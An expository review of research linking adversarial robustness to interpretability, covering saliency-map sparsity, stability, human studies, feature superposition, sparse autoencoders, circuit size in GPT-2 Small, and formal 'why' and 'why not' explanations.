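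Shrinking the sum, unlike shrinking the length, pushes small entries all the way to zero. If a gradient is (3, 0.1), removing the small entry reduces the sum by 0.1 but the length by only about 0.0017. Removing small entries therefore barely helps training under a Euclidean limit, so they remain in the map as a faint haze.

The sum favours a sparse gradient only when some pixels are more informative than others. If a stop sign were brighter by 0.2 in both pixels, the gradients (5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5) would have the same sum and therefore the same penalty. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often carry nearly the same information, so a real map is unlikely to consist of a few isolated dots.

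### A proof for two-layer networks

Researchers noticed the cleaner maps before they could fully explain them. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier work. In 2018, Ross and Doshi-Velez showed that gradient regularisation made networks more robust and easier to interpret. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues reported that the maps of adversarially trained models match features that people can see, and that these models are less accurate on ordinary images. That year, Etmann and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation of the cleaner maps for linear classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums, like the lender's.

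Lunk and colleagues extend the theory to two-class classifiers with one layer of neurons between input and output. Training minimises the sum of the loss, a term for how far an attacker could shift the score, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. They let the numbers of training examples and neurons grow without limit, while ε and the strength of the weight decay shrink to zero in proportion to each other. They prove that the trained networks (strictly, an infinite subsequence of them) approach a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. If several classifiers tie for the lowest loss, the networks approach one that minimises the average size of the gradient plus a multiple of a measure of complexity. If the attacker can change each pixel by ε, the size of the gradient is the sum of its entries, as in the derivation above.

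They illustrate this with points on a flat square. In the middle of the square, labels are assigned by coin flip, so a classifier can draw any boundary there without losing accuracy. Ordinary training produced a boundary that wiggled around individual points. Adversarial training with a separate limit on each coordinate produced a boundary with long stretches parallel to the sides of the square. There, the score depends on only one coordinate, so the gradient's other entry is close to zero. Adversarial training with a Euclidean limit also produced a smoother boundary than ordinary training, but it ran roughly diagonally, so both entries mattered.

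The theorem's assumptions do not closely match practice. It requires ε to shrink slowly as the data grow, whereas developers normally choose a fixed ε. With n examples and n neurons, for instance, ε could be n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million examples. The data must also cover the whole input region without gaps, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that image collections do not, since most arrangements of pixels are not photographs of anything. The term for the attacker's influence matches standard adversarial training exactly only for special choices of loss. The proof does not cover deeper networks, though Lunk and colleagues expect they can extend it to some of them.

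### How sparse the maps are

To test the idea on real images, Lunk and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 neurons to tell frogs from ships, using 10,000 small colour photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR-10. They measured each map's Hoyer sparsity, which is

(√d − s/l) / (√d − 1),

where d is the number of entries in the gradient, s is the sum of their sizes and l is the gradient's length. The score is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries are the same size. Of the two-pixel gradients above, (5, 0) scores 1, (4, 2) scores 0.18 and (3.33, 3.33) scores 0. Halving every entry leaves the score unchanged, which matters because adversarial training shrinks gradients overall. A simpler measure, such as the share of entries below a fixed threshold, would rise even if the pattern stayed the same.

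Ordinary training gave an average score of about 0.12, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training gave 0.20, and the version of the objective used in the theorem gave 0.22. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 entries, so a map would score 0.12 if about 78% of its entries were the same size and the rest were zero, and 0.20 if about 65% were. The increase is modest but in the direction the theory predicts. A map of random numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution would also score about 0.2, so this result alone is no evidence that a person could read the map.

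The Hoyer score also rose with ε in larger networks, both an 18-layer one trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. Some networks trained with a small ε were about as accurate as ordinary ones on unaltered images and still had sparser gradients. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were extremely close to it. When the researchers switched to Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10, the gradients changed in overall size but the Hoyer score did not rise, and it fell slightly at larger values of ε.

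Sparsity cannot fully explain why the maps look better, because maps from Euclidean training look better too. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, reproduce maps from an ImageNet network trained against Euclidean attacks. The object's shape is visible in them, while the ordinary network's maps resemble random noise. They argue that people do not notice tiny changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore such changes should come to rely on features more like those that people use. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on images with either the textures or the shapes destroyed, and found that adversarially trained and ordinary networks respond to very different features. Later researchers cite the work as evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape.

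A readable map also doesn't show that the model's answer is right. Lunk and colleagues drew maps of a hummingbird photograph for two wrong classes, "goldfish" and "tennis ball". Even for these classes, the robust networks' maps were sparser and more structured than the ordinary network's. A user who saw only the tidy map for "goldfish" might take it as evidence that the photograph shows a goldfish.

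### Sparser maps can be less stable

A useful map should also stay much the same when the image barely changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet). They also trained a third kind of network, which combined adversarial training with a step that blurs its internal signals after the first block of layers.

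They measured stability in two ways. For input-side stability, they added random noise to an image without changing the model's answer, and checked how similar the new map was to the old one. Adversarial training improved this on all three collections. For output-side stability, they compared the change in the map with the change in the model's output scores, and adversarial training did worse on this measure. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps. Its sparsity column uses the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels account for most of the map's total.

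| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Output-side instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, blurred | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
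| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, blurred | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, blurred | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues explain the result through curvature. They show that in a single-layer model, the difference between the maps of two nearby images is at most the distance between the images, multiplied by the squared length of the weight vector and by the maximum curvature of the function that turns the weighted sum into a score. Adversarial training penalises the size of the gradient, not how quickly it changes. A score could therefore have a gentle slope everywhere while the direction of that slope kept changing, so that small changes to the image produced different maps. Blurring the internal signals is meant to remove these rapid changes.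 It lowered the instability on every dataset, but never to the level seen with ordinary training, and it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

The loss of output-side stability may be partly due to how it is measured. Suppose noise changes an ordinary model's map by 40% and its scores by 4 points, a ratio of 10. If the same noise changes a robust model's map by 20% and its scores by 1 point, the ratio is 20. The robust model looks twice as unstable, although its map changed half as much. Adversarial training aims to keep the scores stable, so it tends to shrink the number we divide by. The improvement in input-side stability is consistent with this explanation. Input-side stability is also the more relevant measure for someone who wants the same map from two nearly identical photographs.

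Adversarial training did not make the maps less faithful overall. Bhusal and colleagues removed the pixels each map ranked highest and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly, because the map identifies the pixels the model uses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the faithfulness score for plain gradient maps from 0.20 to 0.23. It raised the score for integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph, from 0.42 to 0.49. On the other two collections, the plain maps scored about the same with and without adversarial training.

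All of these experiments used image networks of moderate size. Bhusal and colleagues do not know whether their results hold for larger vision models or for explanations that do not use the gradient.

### Malware detectors with more even explanations

Cresswell notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) that the benefit for explanations may not extend beyond images, because robust features in other data need not match patterns that people can perceive. In malware detection, more robust detectors can even have less selective explanations. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, studied programs that decide whether a phone app is malicious. These detectors use more than a million yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages. To disguise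 a malicious app, an attacker adds harmless features that the app never uses. Adding too many is impractical, so the attacker can make only a limited number of changes.

In the two-pixel example, the most even gradient was the best defence against an attacker who could make only a limited total change. Sec-SVM, one of the five detectors, applies the same idea by capping the weight of every feature, which limits the gradient's largest entry. Melis and colleagues tested the detectors on two collections of about 127,000 and 130,000 apps. The detectors that best withstood attack tended to have the most even explanations, the opposite of the pattern in images.

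For one malicious app from the FakeInstaller family, the ten most influential features make up about 62% of the explanation from a detector without capped weights, led by permission to send text messages at 10%. For Sec-SVM, the top ten make up only about 34%, with each between 3.4% and 3.5%. An analyst therefore has to go through many more features to account for the same share of Sec-SVM's decision, and the order of the top ten means almost nothing. For an app from another family, an attacker had to add 39 features to fool Sec-SVM and 31 to fool the other detector.

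The link was strong for integrated gradients and for a method that multiplies each gradient entry by the feature's value, which gives features absent from the app a score of zero. The plain gradient gave no reliable information about robustness. Melis and colleagues did not use adversarial training, and five detectors are too few to rule out other causes of the pattern. Still, the result agrees with the derivation, and it means that a developer cannot assume robustness in general will produce short explanations, since the kind of attack the model has to resist also matters.

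### Whether people understand robust models better

A saliency map depends only on the function from inputs to outputs. The lender's formula and the network with 3,000 numbers compute the same function, so they have the same gradient, (3, −4), for every applicant. Adversarial training could therefore tidy a model's maps without making its internal workings easier to read. In a 2020 review of the field, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warned that claims that robust models are closer to human vision rested mostly on looking at pictures. They knew of no formal study with human subjects that had confirmed the idea.

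Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from 1 to 5, without telling them which network produced each one. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the network's decision was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 for those that also had blurring. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the blurred network's map easiest to understand. Some described the maps from adversarial training alone as sharper but incomplete.

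These ratings measure satisfaction, and nobody tested whether the students could predict what a network would do. Agreement with "I trust the model's classification" rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. Yet on the two image collections in the survey, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images. People who rely on such maps could therefore trust the less accurate model more.

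In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could predict the responses of single units, the parts of a network that respond to particular patterns in an image. Each participant saw nine images that made a unit respond strongly and nine that made it respond weakly, then had to say which of two new photographs would make it respond more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks, including an ordinary and a robust version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

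The example images were either real photographs or synthetic. To make a synthetic image, software repeatedly alters the pixels in whatever direction most increases the unit's response. In an ordinary network, this tends to produce patterns that strongly activate the unit but mean nothing to a person, much as an adversarial example does. A robust network has fewer such patterns. With synthetic images, participants did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. They also did better on it than on any other network except GoogLeNet, the oldest in the study.

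Real photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network, including the robust one. With photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. This suggests that robustness improved the synthetic images more than it made the units easier to understand. The synthetic images depend on the input gradient, which adversarial training changes, while the photographs are chosen using only a record of which images excite the unit. Participants also did much worse when the new photographs produced less extreme responses, so the 80% score overstates how well they understood a unit. The study included only one robust network, and it tested units one at a time, so it would miss any feature that a network spreads across many units.

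Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked whether robust models sort images into the same categories as people. They took four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the four models confidently labelled differently. One model might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty participants chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each picture.

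Each model did about as well as chance on the pictures designed around that model, predicting an individual participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted the individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the models matched it only about half the time.

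The chance-level scores partly follow from the design. The two models behind each picture give opposite answers, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four models has to be about 50%. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a model whose categories matched people's would still have reached about 86%, and none came close. Their experiment therefore shows that none of the four stands out as human-like, but it cannot show how often robust models disagree with people on ordinary photographs.

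Better evidence for a general gap comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. On average they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these models agreed with people no more often than the rest. Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary models for comparison, so adversarial training may still bring a model's categories closer to human ones. They cite a 2020 experiment that suggests it does. The experiment used small, simple images, and people tended to agree with the robust model when it and an ordinary one disagreed.

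Agreement with human categories is also different from transparency. An opaque network could sort every picture exactly as people do, and the lender's formula could be easy to follow yet refuse applicants whom every loan officer would approve. Reznik and colleagues asked participants what they saw in a picture, not what a model would answer or why. Their results are still relevant, because people who know nothing about a model's workings may assume that it sees what they see. On the pictures designed around a particular robust model, someone who predicted its answers this way would be wrong about half the time.

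## Overlapping features as a shared cause of fragility and opacity

Adversarial training makes a network's saliency maps cleaner, but cleaner maps do not show whether its internal workings have become easier to interpret. One hypothesis implies that the internal workings should become easier to interpret too. It holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions, and that the resulting overlap makes them both hard to interpret and vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If so, training that reduces the overlap should make a network both more robust and more transparent.

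### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as fur in a photograph. Researchers usually treat the outputs of a layer's neurons as the coordinates of a point, and each feature as a direction. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves in that direction. A layer has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has neurons. If it stores more features than that, some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

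In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five feature values into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, in directions at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

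Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so their overlap is the cosine of 72°, or about 0.31. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31 when it should give 0. Researchers call this false signal interference. The network can filter it out by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. This works while few features are present at once. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, its reading is 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the subtraction.

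The overlap also makes single neurons hard to interpret. Suppose the first feature's direction lies along the first neuron. That neuron's output is then 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for either of its neighbours and −0.81 for either of the other two. Someone who sees an output of 0.31 cannot tell whether the first feature is weakly present or a neighbour is fully present. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called "polysemantic". Elhage and colleagues report that it seems rare for a neuron in a large language model to match one clear feature.

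A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If a layer of two neurons stores two features at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. The features still don't overlap, and anyone who knows their directions can read them exactly. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition.

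### How overlap could help an attacker

Suppose 100 input features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. On an ordinary input only a few are present, so the interference is small. If an attacker increases all 100 by 0.05, the total length of the change is √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5, and the reading of the target moves by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. A change of the same length to just one of the features would move the reading by only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

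The attacker has moved the target's reading as far as a change of 0.5 in the target feature would, without changing that feature. An attacker who splits the change between the target and the other 100 features moves the reading by about 0.71. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by 0.05. A filter that handles everyday interference well can therefore fail against an attacker.

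Elhage and colleagues tested this on their small networks with attacks that changed inputs by up to 10% of their average length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to speculate about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

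Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that overlap between features (superposition) may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks that each had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more overlap, and networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs, because each feature then pushes the reading of its opposite below zero, where the network discards it.

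They also tested whether robustness affects overlap by training new toy networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked examples. This reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. So in toy networks, overlap and robustness each affect the other. But many adversarially trained networks were more robust than their overlap would predict, so the arrangement of the features also seems to affect robustness.

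*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the inputs come in groups and the right answer is the group with the largest total. The researchers could therefore confirm that an attack had changed the network's answer but not the right one. When the network had as many dimensions as groups, it represented the groups at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, the groups' representations overlapped and attacks succeeded. The direction of these attacks nearly matched the best direction calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

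Overlap may also explain why an attack made for one network often works on another. With seven groups in two dimensions, 18% of attacks carried over between separately trained networks when the inputs were independent. When patterns in the data pushed the networks towards the same arrangement, 94% of attacks carried over.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a more realistic image classifier, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Narrowing that layer from ten dimensions to two reduced accuracy from 81% to 54%. Resistance to attack also fell, even after adjusting for the lower accuracy. Shi and colleagues, who cite the paper's 2026 version, instead describe resistance to attack as low and roughly constant, so this evidence is weaker than the toy results.

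Removing the overlap does not always remove the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues also trained a network to add whole numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. The network stored its features at right angles, so they did not overlap, but its method relied on precise values of sine and cosine waves, and attacks that disturbed those values succeeded. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable in controlled settings, but it is not necessary. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the 2026 version, presents superposition as complementing explanations based on the data or the architecture.

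### Estimating overlap in real networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activity plus a penalty on the total size of the entries, and the penalty pushes most entries to zero. Some versions instead keep only the few largest entries. A layer of 512 neurons might have a list of 4,096 entries, with only 32 nonzero for a given input. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one feature.

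Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. One version was trained normally, and other researchers had adversarially trained the remaining three against increasingly large attacks. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition in those networks, because overlapping features should be harder to separate.

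The experiment tests only whether robustness reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not test the reverse because they had no way to change the overlap in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changed. The measure is also indirect, because an autoencoder could rebuild a robust network's activity more accurately if that activity varied in fewer ways, whether or not the features overlapped less. Shi and colleagues likewise note that nobody has tested for such alternative causes.

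In ResNet18's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351. This is somewhat better evidence for the mechanism, because one would expect such an increase if attackers nudge many features at once.

The closest test of the reverse direction in ordinary image networks involved accidental errors rather than adversarial attacks. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features with features that mostly respond to one kind of thing, training a simple classifier on each set using 100 ImageNet classes. With correct labels, all the classifiers were right on 66% to 67% of images. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, the classifier with ordinary features fell to 34.4%, while one that used a sparse autoencoder's features reached 45.9% and one whose underlying network could not produce negative features reached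 48.1%. The classifiers with clearer features also did better on noisy images.

### When robust networks gain features

If superposition were the main source of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a different measure. They ran a layer's activity through a sparse autoencoder and calculated each entry's share, p, of the total activity. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

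F = exp(−Σ p ln p).

If four features each have a quarter of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker ones count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true level of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained networks of many sizes on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. When the networks had to distinguish only two classes, the number of effective features grew, sometimes doubling. With ten classes, it tended to fall, by up to 60%. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

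The researchers call these two patterns abundance and scarcity. A network with spare capacity seems to add features that help it resist attacks, while one short of capacity loses some features. Both can occur in the same network. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared.

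In some three-class tasks, mild adversarial training increased the feature count but stronger training reduced it below its starting level. These results do not fit the pattern, and Bereska and colleagues cannot explain them. They also warn that the count depends on the autoencoder's settings, so it is useful for comparing networks but is not a literal number of features.

### Which features robust networks drop

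Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks rely partly on "non-robust" features, patterns that help predict the right answer but that an attacker can disrupt with a tiny change. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asked whether adversarial training removes these features. Elimadi found that, among toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, those trained adversarially stored fewer features than ordinary ones, and that the dropped features interfered more with the rest.

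In a second experiment, Elimadi decided in advance which features would be fragile by multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary networks kept all 100 at the two sparsest levels.

The experiment's design made this exact match likely. A weak feature's value never exceeded 0.2, while the attacks had a length of roughly 0.9 or more, enough to erase or fake any weak feature. Dropping the weak features also added little to the network's loss, because the loss depended on squared errors and the strong features were 30 times as large. Elimadi had chosen the four sparsity levels because adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features in that range. The experiment shows how robust training can reduce superposition, but it doesn't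 establish that real networks divide their features this neatly, or that the features attackers target most are unimportant for the task.

### Circuits in a language model

To understand a network, people need to know how its parts work together as well as what its features are. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. Superposition also makes circuits harder to read, because overlapping features can appear to affect one another through connections that serve no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) came to see such connections as a central problem for explaining a model's general behaviour and not just its answer to one prompt.

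Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether robust training makes circuits smaller. Elimadi started with one copy of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and trained one version of it normally and others adversarially on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The attacks altered the numbers that represent each token inside the model, not the text. They raised the loss by 0.36 in the main robust version and by 1.64 in the normally trained one.

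The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer should be Anna. Both versions were right more than 99% of the time. In sparse autoencoders trained on each version, 1,612 features were active at the relevant words for the ordinary version and 1,196 for the robust one, 26% fewer.

To find the circuit, Elimadi treated the model as a graph of 156 parts with 32,491 connections, and ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the answer. The circuit keeps the top-ranked connections as they are. All the others carry the values they would have had if the names in the prompt were swapped. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the model's behaviour it recovers:

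faithfulness = (circuit's score − swapped score) / (full model's score − swapped score).

The score measures how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one. Suppose it is 4 for the full model and −4 when the names are swapped. A circuit that scores 3.2 has a faithfulness of 7.2/8, or 90%. One that scores 1.6 still favours the right name, but its faithfulness is only 70%.

| Faithfulness | Connections needed, ordinary model | Connections needed, robust model |
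|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needs more connections than the ordinary one to reproduce 70% of the behaviour, but far fewer to reproduce 90% or more. Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a proper circuit, because too much of the behaviour is missing. By that standard, the robust model's circuit is never larger than the ordinary one's. The pattern at 90% and 95% also held for three other robust versions that passed the same checks, and for a pair of models trained on different text.

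The exact ratios are less certain. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 connections, so the true thresholds lie between them. With 1,000 connections, the two models had similar faithfulness, at 87% and 91%, but the ordinary model then improved very slowly. The robust model's faithfulness reached 97% with 2,000 connections, dropped to 92% with 4,000 and rose again to 98% with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and the ordinary model 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one.

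Even 1,000 connections, about 3% of the total, are too many for a person to take in at once. The ordinary model needs 16,000 at 95%, about half the total, so that "circuit" does little to narrow the search. A different method of ranking connections might find smaller circuits in either model.

The robust model did worse than the ordinary one on a second task. Given the start of a date range, such as "from 1732 to 17", a model should favour endings above 32. Elimadi scored this as the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. The ordinary model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, and across versions the score generally fell as robustness rose. The robust model also used 36% fewer features, and its circuit needed 2,000 connections to reach 95% faithfulness, compared with 8,000 for the ordinary model. Elimadi does not treat this as evidence that robustness simplifies circuits,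 because a model that does a task less well may need fewer features and connections for it.

### Whether the studies conflict

Gorton and Lewis's results suggest that robust training reduces superposition, while those of Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training can increase it. Both teams studied ResNet-18, but with different images and measures. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. According to Bereska and colleagues, a network of the same size is more likely to be short of capacity on ImageNet and so to lose features. The same could be true of GPT-2 Small, which has to predict all kinds of text with relatively few parameters.

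The measures can also move in different directions without contradicting each other. Suppose adversarial training changes a layer's activity from one dominant feature and three weak ones to four equal ones. The effective count rises from 2.6 to 4, although the network has gained no features and their directions may overlap no more than before. An autoencoder might reconstruct the new activity more accurately. The robust version of GPT-2 Small used fewer features on the names task, but its circuit was no smaller at 85% faithfulness.

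The studies disagree about whether adversarial training always reduces superposition. The results of Bereska and colleagues are good evidence that it does not, provided that their count roughly tracks the number of features. Shi and colleagues conclude more narrowly that overlap causes vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody has established how often it does so in deep networks. This conclusion fits all the studies.

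The studies of real networks share a weakness because they rely on sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Elimadi reduced this risk by repeating the GPT-2 feature counts with three separately trained autoencoders for each model, and by adding a measure of simplicity that does not use an autoencoder. Both checks showed a change in the same direction.

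Scale is another limit, because GPT-2 Small is tiny compared with current language models. A larger model has more capacity but also has to do far more, so we can't tell from size alone whether it would gain or lose features. Attacks on a model's internal numbers also differ from attacks by a user, who can change only the input text.

### Whether representing less is a gain

If robust models are easier to read because they contain less information, the improvement may not be worth having. A lender could simplify the formula 3a − 4b, where a is income and b is debt, by leaving out debt. The result, 3a, is easier to read and robust to errors in the debt figures, but it is a worse model because it would approve every applicant with any income.

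To tell whether a real model has made this kind of trade, we need to know what it dropped. On the names task, the robust GPT-2 was about as accurate as the ordinary one and needed a smaller circuit at high faithfulness, which makes that behaviour easier to check. But the same training made the model worse at the dates task. Someone who needed only the names task could reasonably prefer the robust model, since an auditor would have less to examine. The loss would matter more for a general-purpose assistant, and a test on names alone would not reveal it.

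A fair comparison of the two models' readability would match them on everything the user needs. Elimadi matched them on one task, so some of the improvement in readability could come from lost ability on other tasks, and a smaller or less capable ordinary model might be just as readable.

Gorton and Lewis think that making a network robust must reduce its abilities if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, because removing superposition also removes the extra capacity it provides. Bereska and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that a network with enough capacity might become robust without losing abilities. By their measure, though, such a network would contain more features than before, so people trying to understand it could have more to interpret.

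## Whether explanations and readable designs help find and prevent faults

Training a model to be robust can change how readable it is. Readability may also affect robustness, because someone who knows why a model gave an answer may be able to work out what would make it give a wrong one. For one exact kind of explanation, researchers have proved that a complete list of reasons for a decision contains the same information as a complete list of ways to reverse it. Exact explanations require too much computation for large networks, though, so most people use approximate ones, which are less reliable for finding a model's faults.

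### Exact explanations and the changes that reverse a decision

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) uses a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "read" if the text is short (x₁) and either starts a new thread (x₂) or comes from an author the person knows (x₃). In symbols, the condition is x₁ and (x₂ or x₃). Suppose all three are true of a text.

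An explanation, in this exact sense, is a set of facts that guarantees the answer whatever the other facts are, and that includes no unnecessary facts. This text has two explanations, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. A flipping set is a set of facts that can reverse the answer if they change, and it also includes no unnecessary facts. This text has two flipping sets, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that each family determines the other. The explanations are the minimal sets that share a member with every flipping set, and the flipping sets are the minimal sets that share a member with every explanation. If an explanation shared no member with some flipping set, we could reverse the answer by changing the flipping set while keeping every fact in the explanation the same, so the explanation would not guarantee the answer. If we hold fixed a set that shares a member with every flipping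 set, at least one member of each flipping set cannot change, so the answer cannot change either.

Anyone with the complete list of explanations can therefore work out every way to reverse the decision without running the model again. An incomplete list can lead them to the wrong changes. Ignatiev and colleagues inspect a tree with only four features by eye and report {short, new thread} as the only explanation for a text like this one. If that were right, changing the thread alone would reverse the decision. It doesn't, because the author is known, and {short, known author} is a second explanation that they overlooked.

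A flipping set is also not necessarily a fault. If people skip long texts, a model that changes its answer when a text gets longer is working properly. The list shows an engineer where to look, but someone still has to use the specification to decide which reversals are wrong.

The result is closely connected to robustness. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) shows that the same relationship holds when each change must stay within a distance ε, and that a flipping set then exists exactly when an adversarial example does. We can check this with the lender's formula, 3a − 4b, for the applicant who earns £20,000, owes £10,000 and scores 2.

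| Largest error in each figure | Flipping sets | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| £2,500 | None | Nothing needs to stay fixed |
| £4,000 | Income and debts together | Income; or debts |
| £6,000 | Debts | Debts |
| £7,000 | Income; or debts | Income and debts together |

A £4,000 error in the income figure can lower the score by 1.2, and the same error in the debts figure can lower it by 1.6. Only both errors together can reverse the approval, so the lender can rule out a reversal by verifying either figure. If errors are no larger than £2,500, even both together can't reverse the approval, so it is fully robust and the explanation is empty. The lender's 3,000-number network makes the same decisions as the formula, so it has the same explanations, however hard it is to read.

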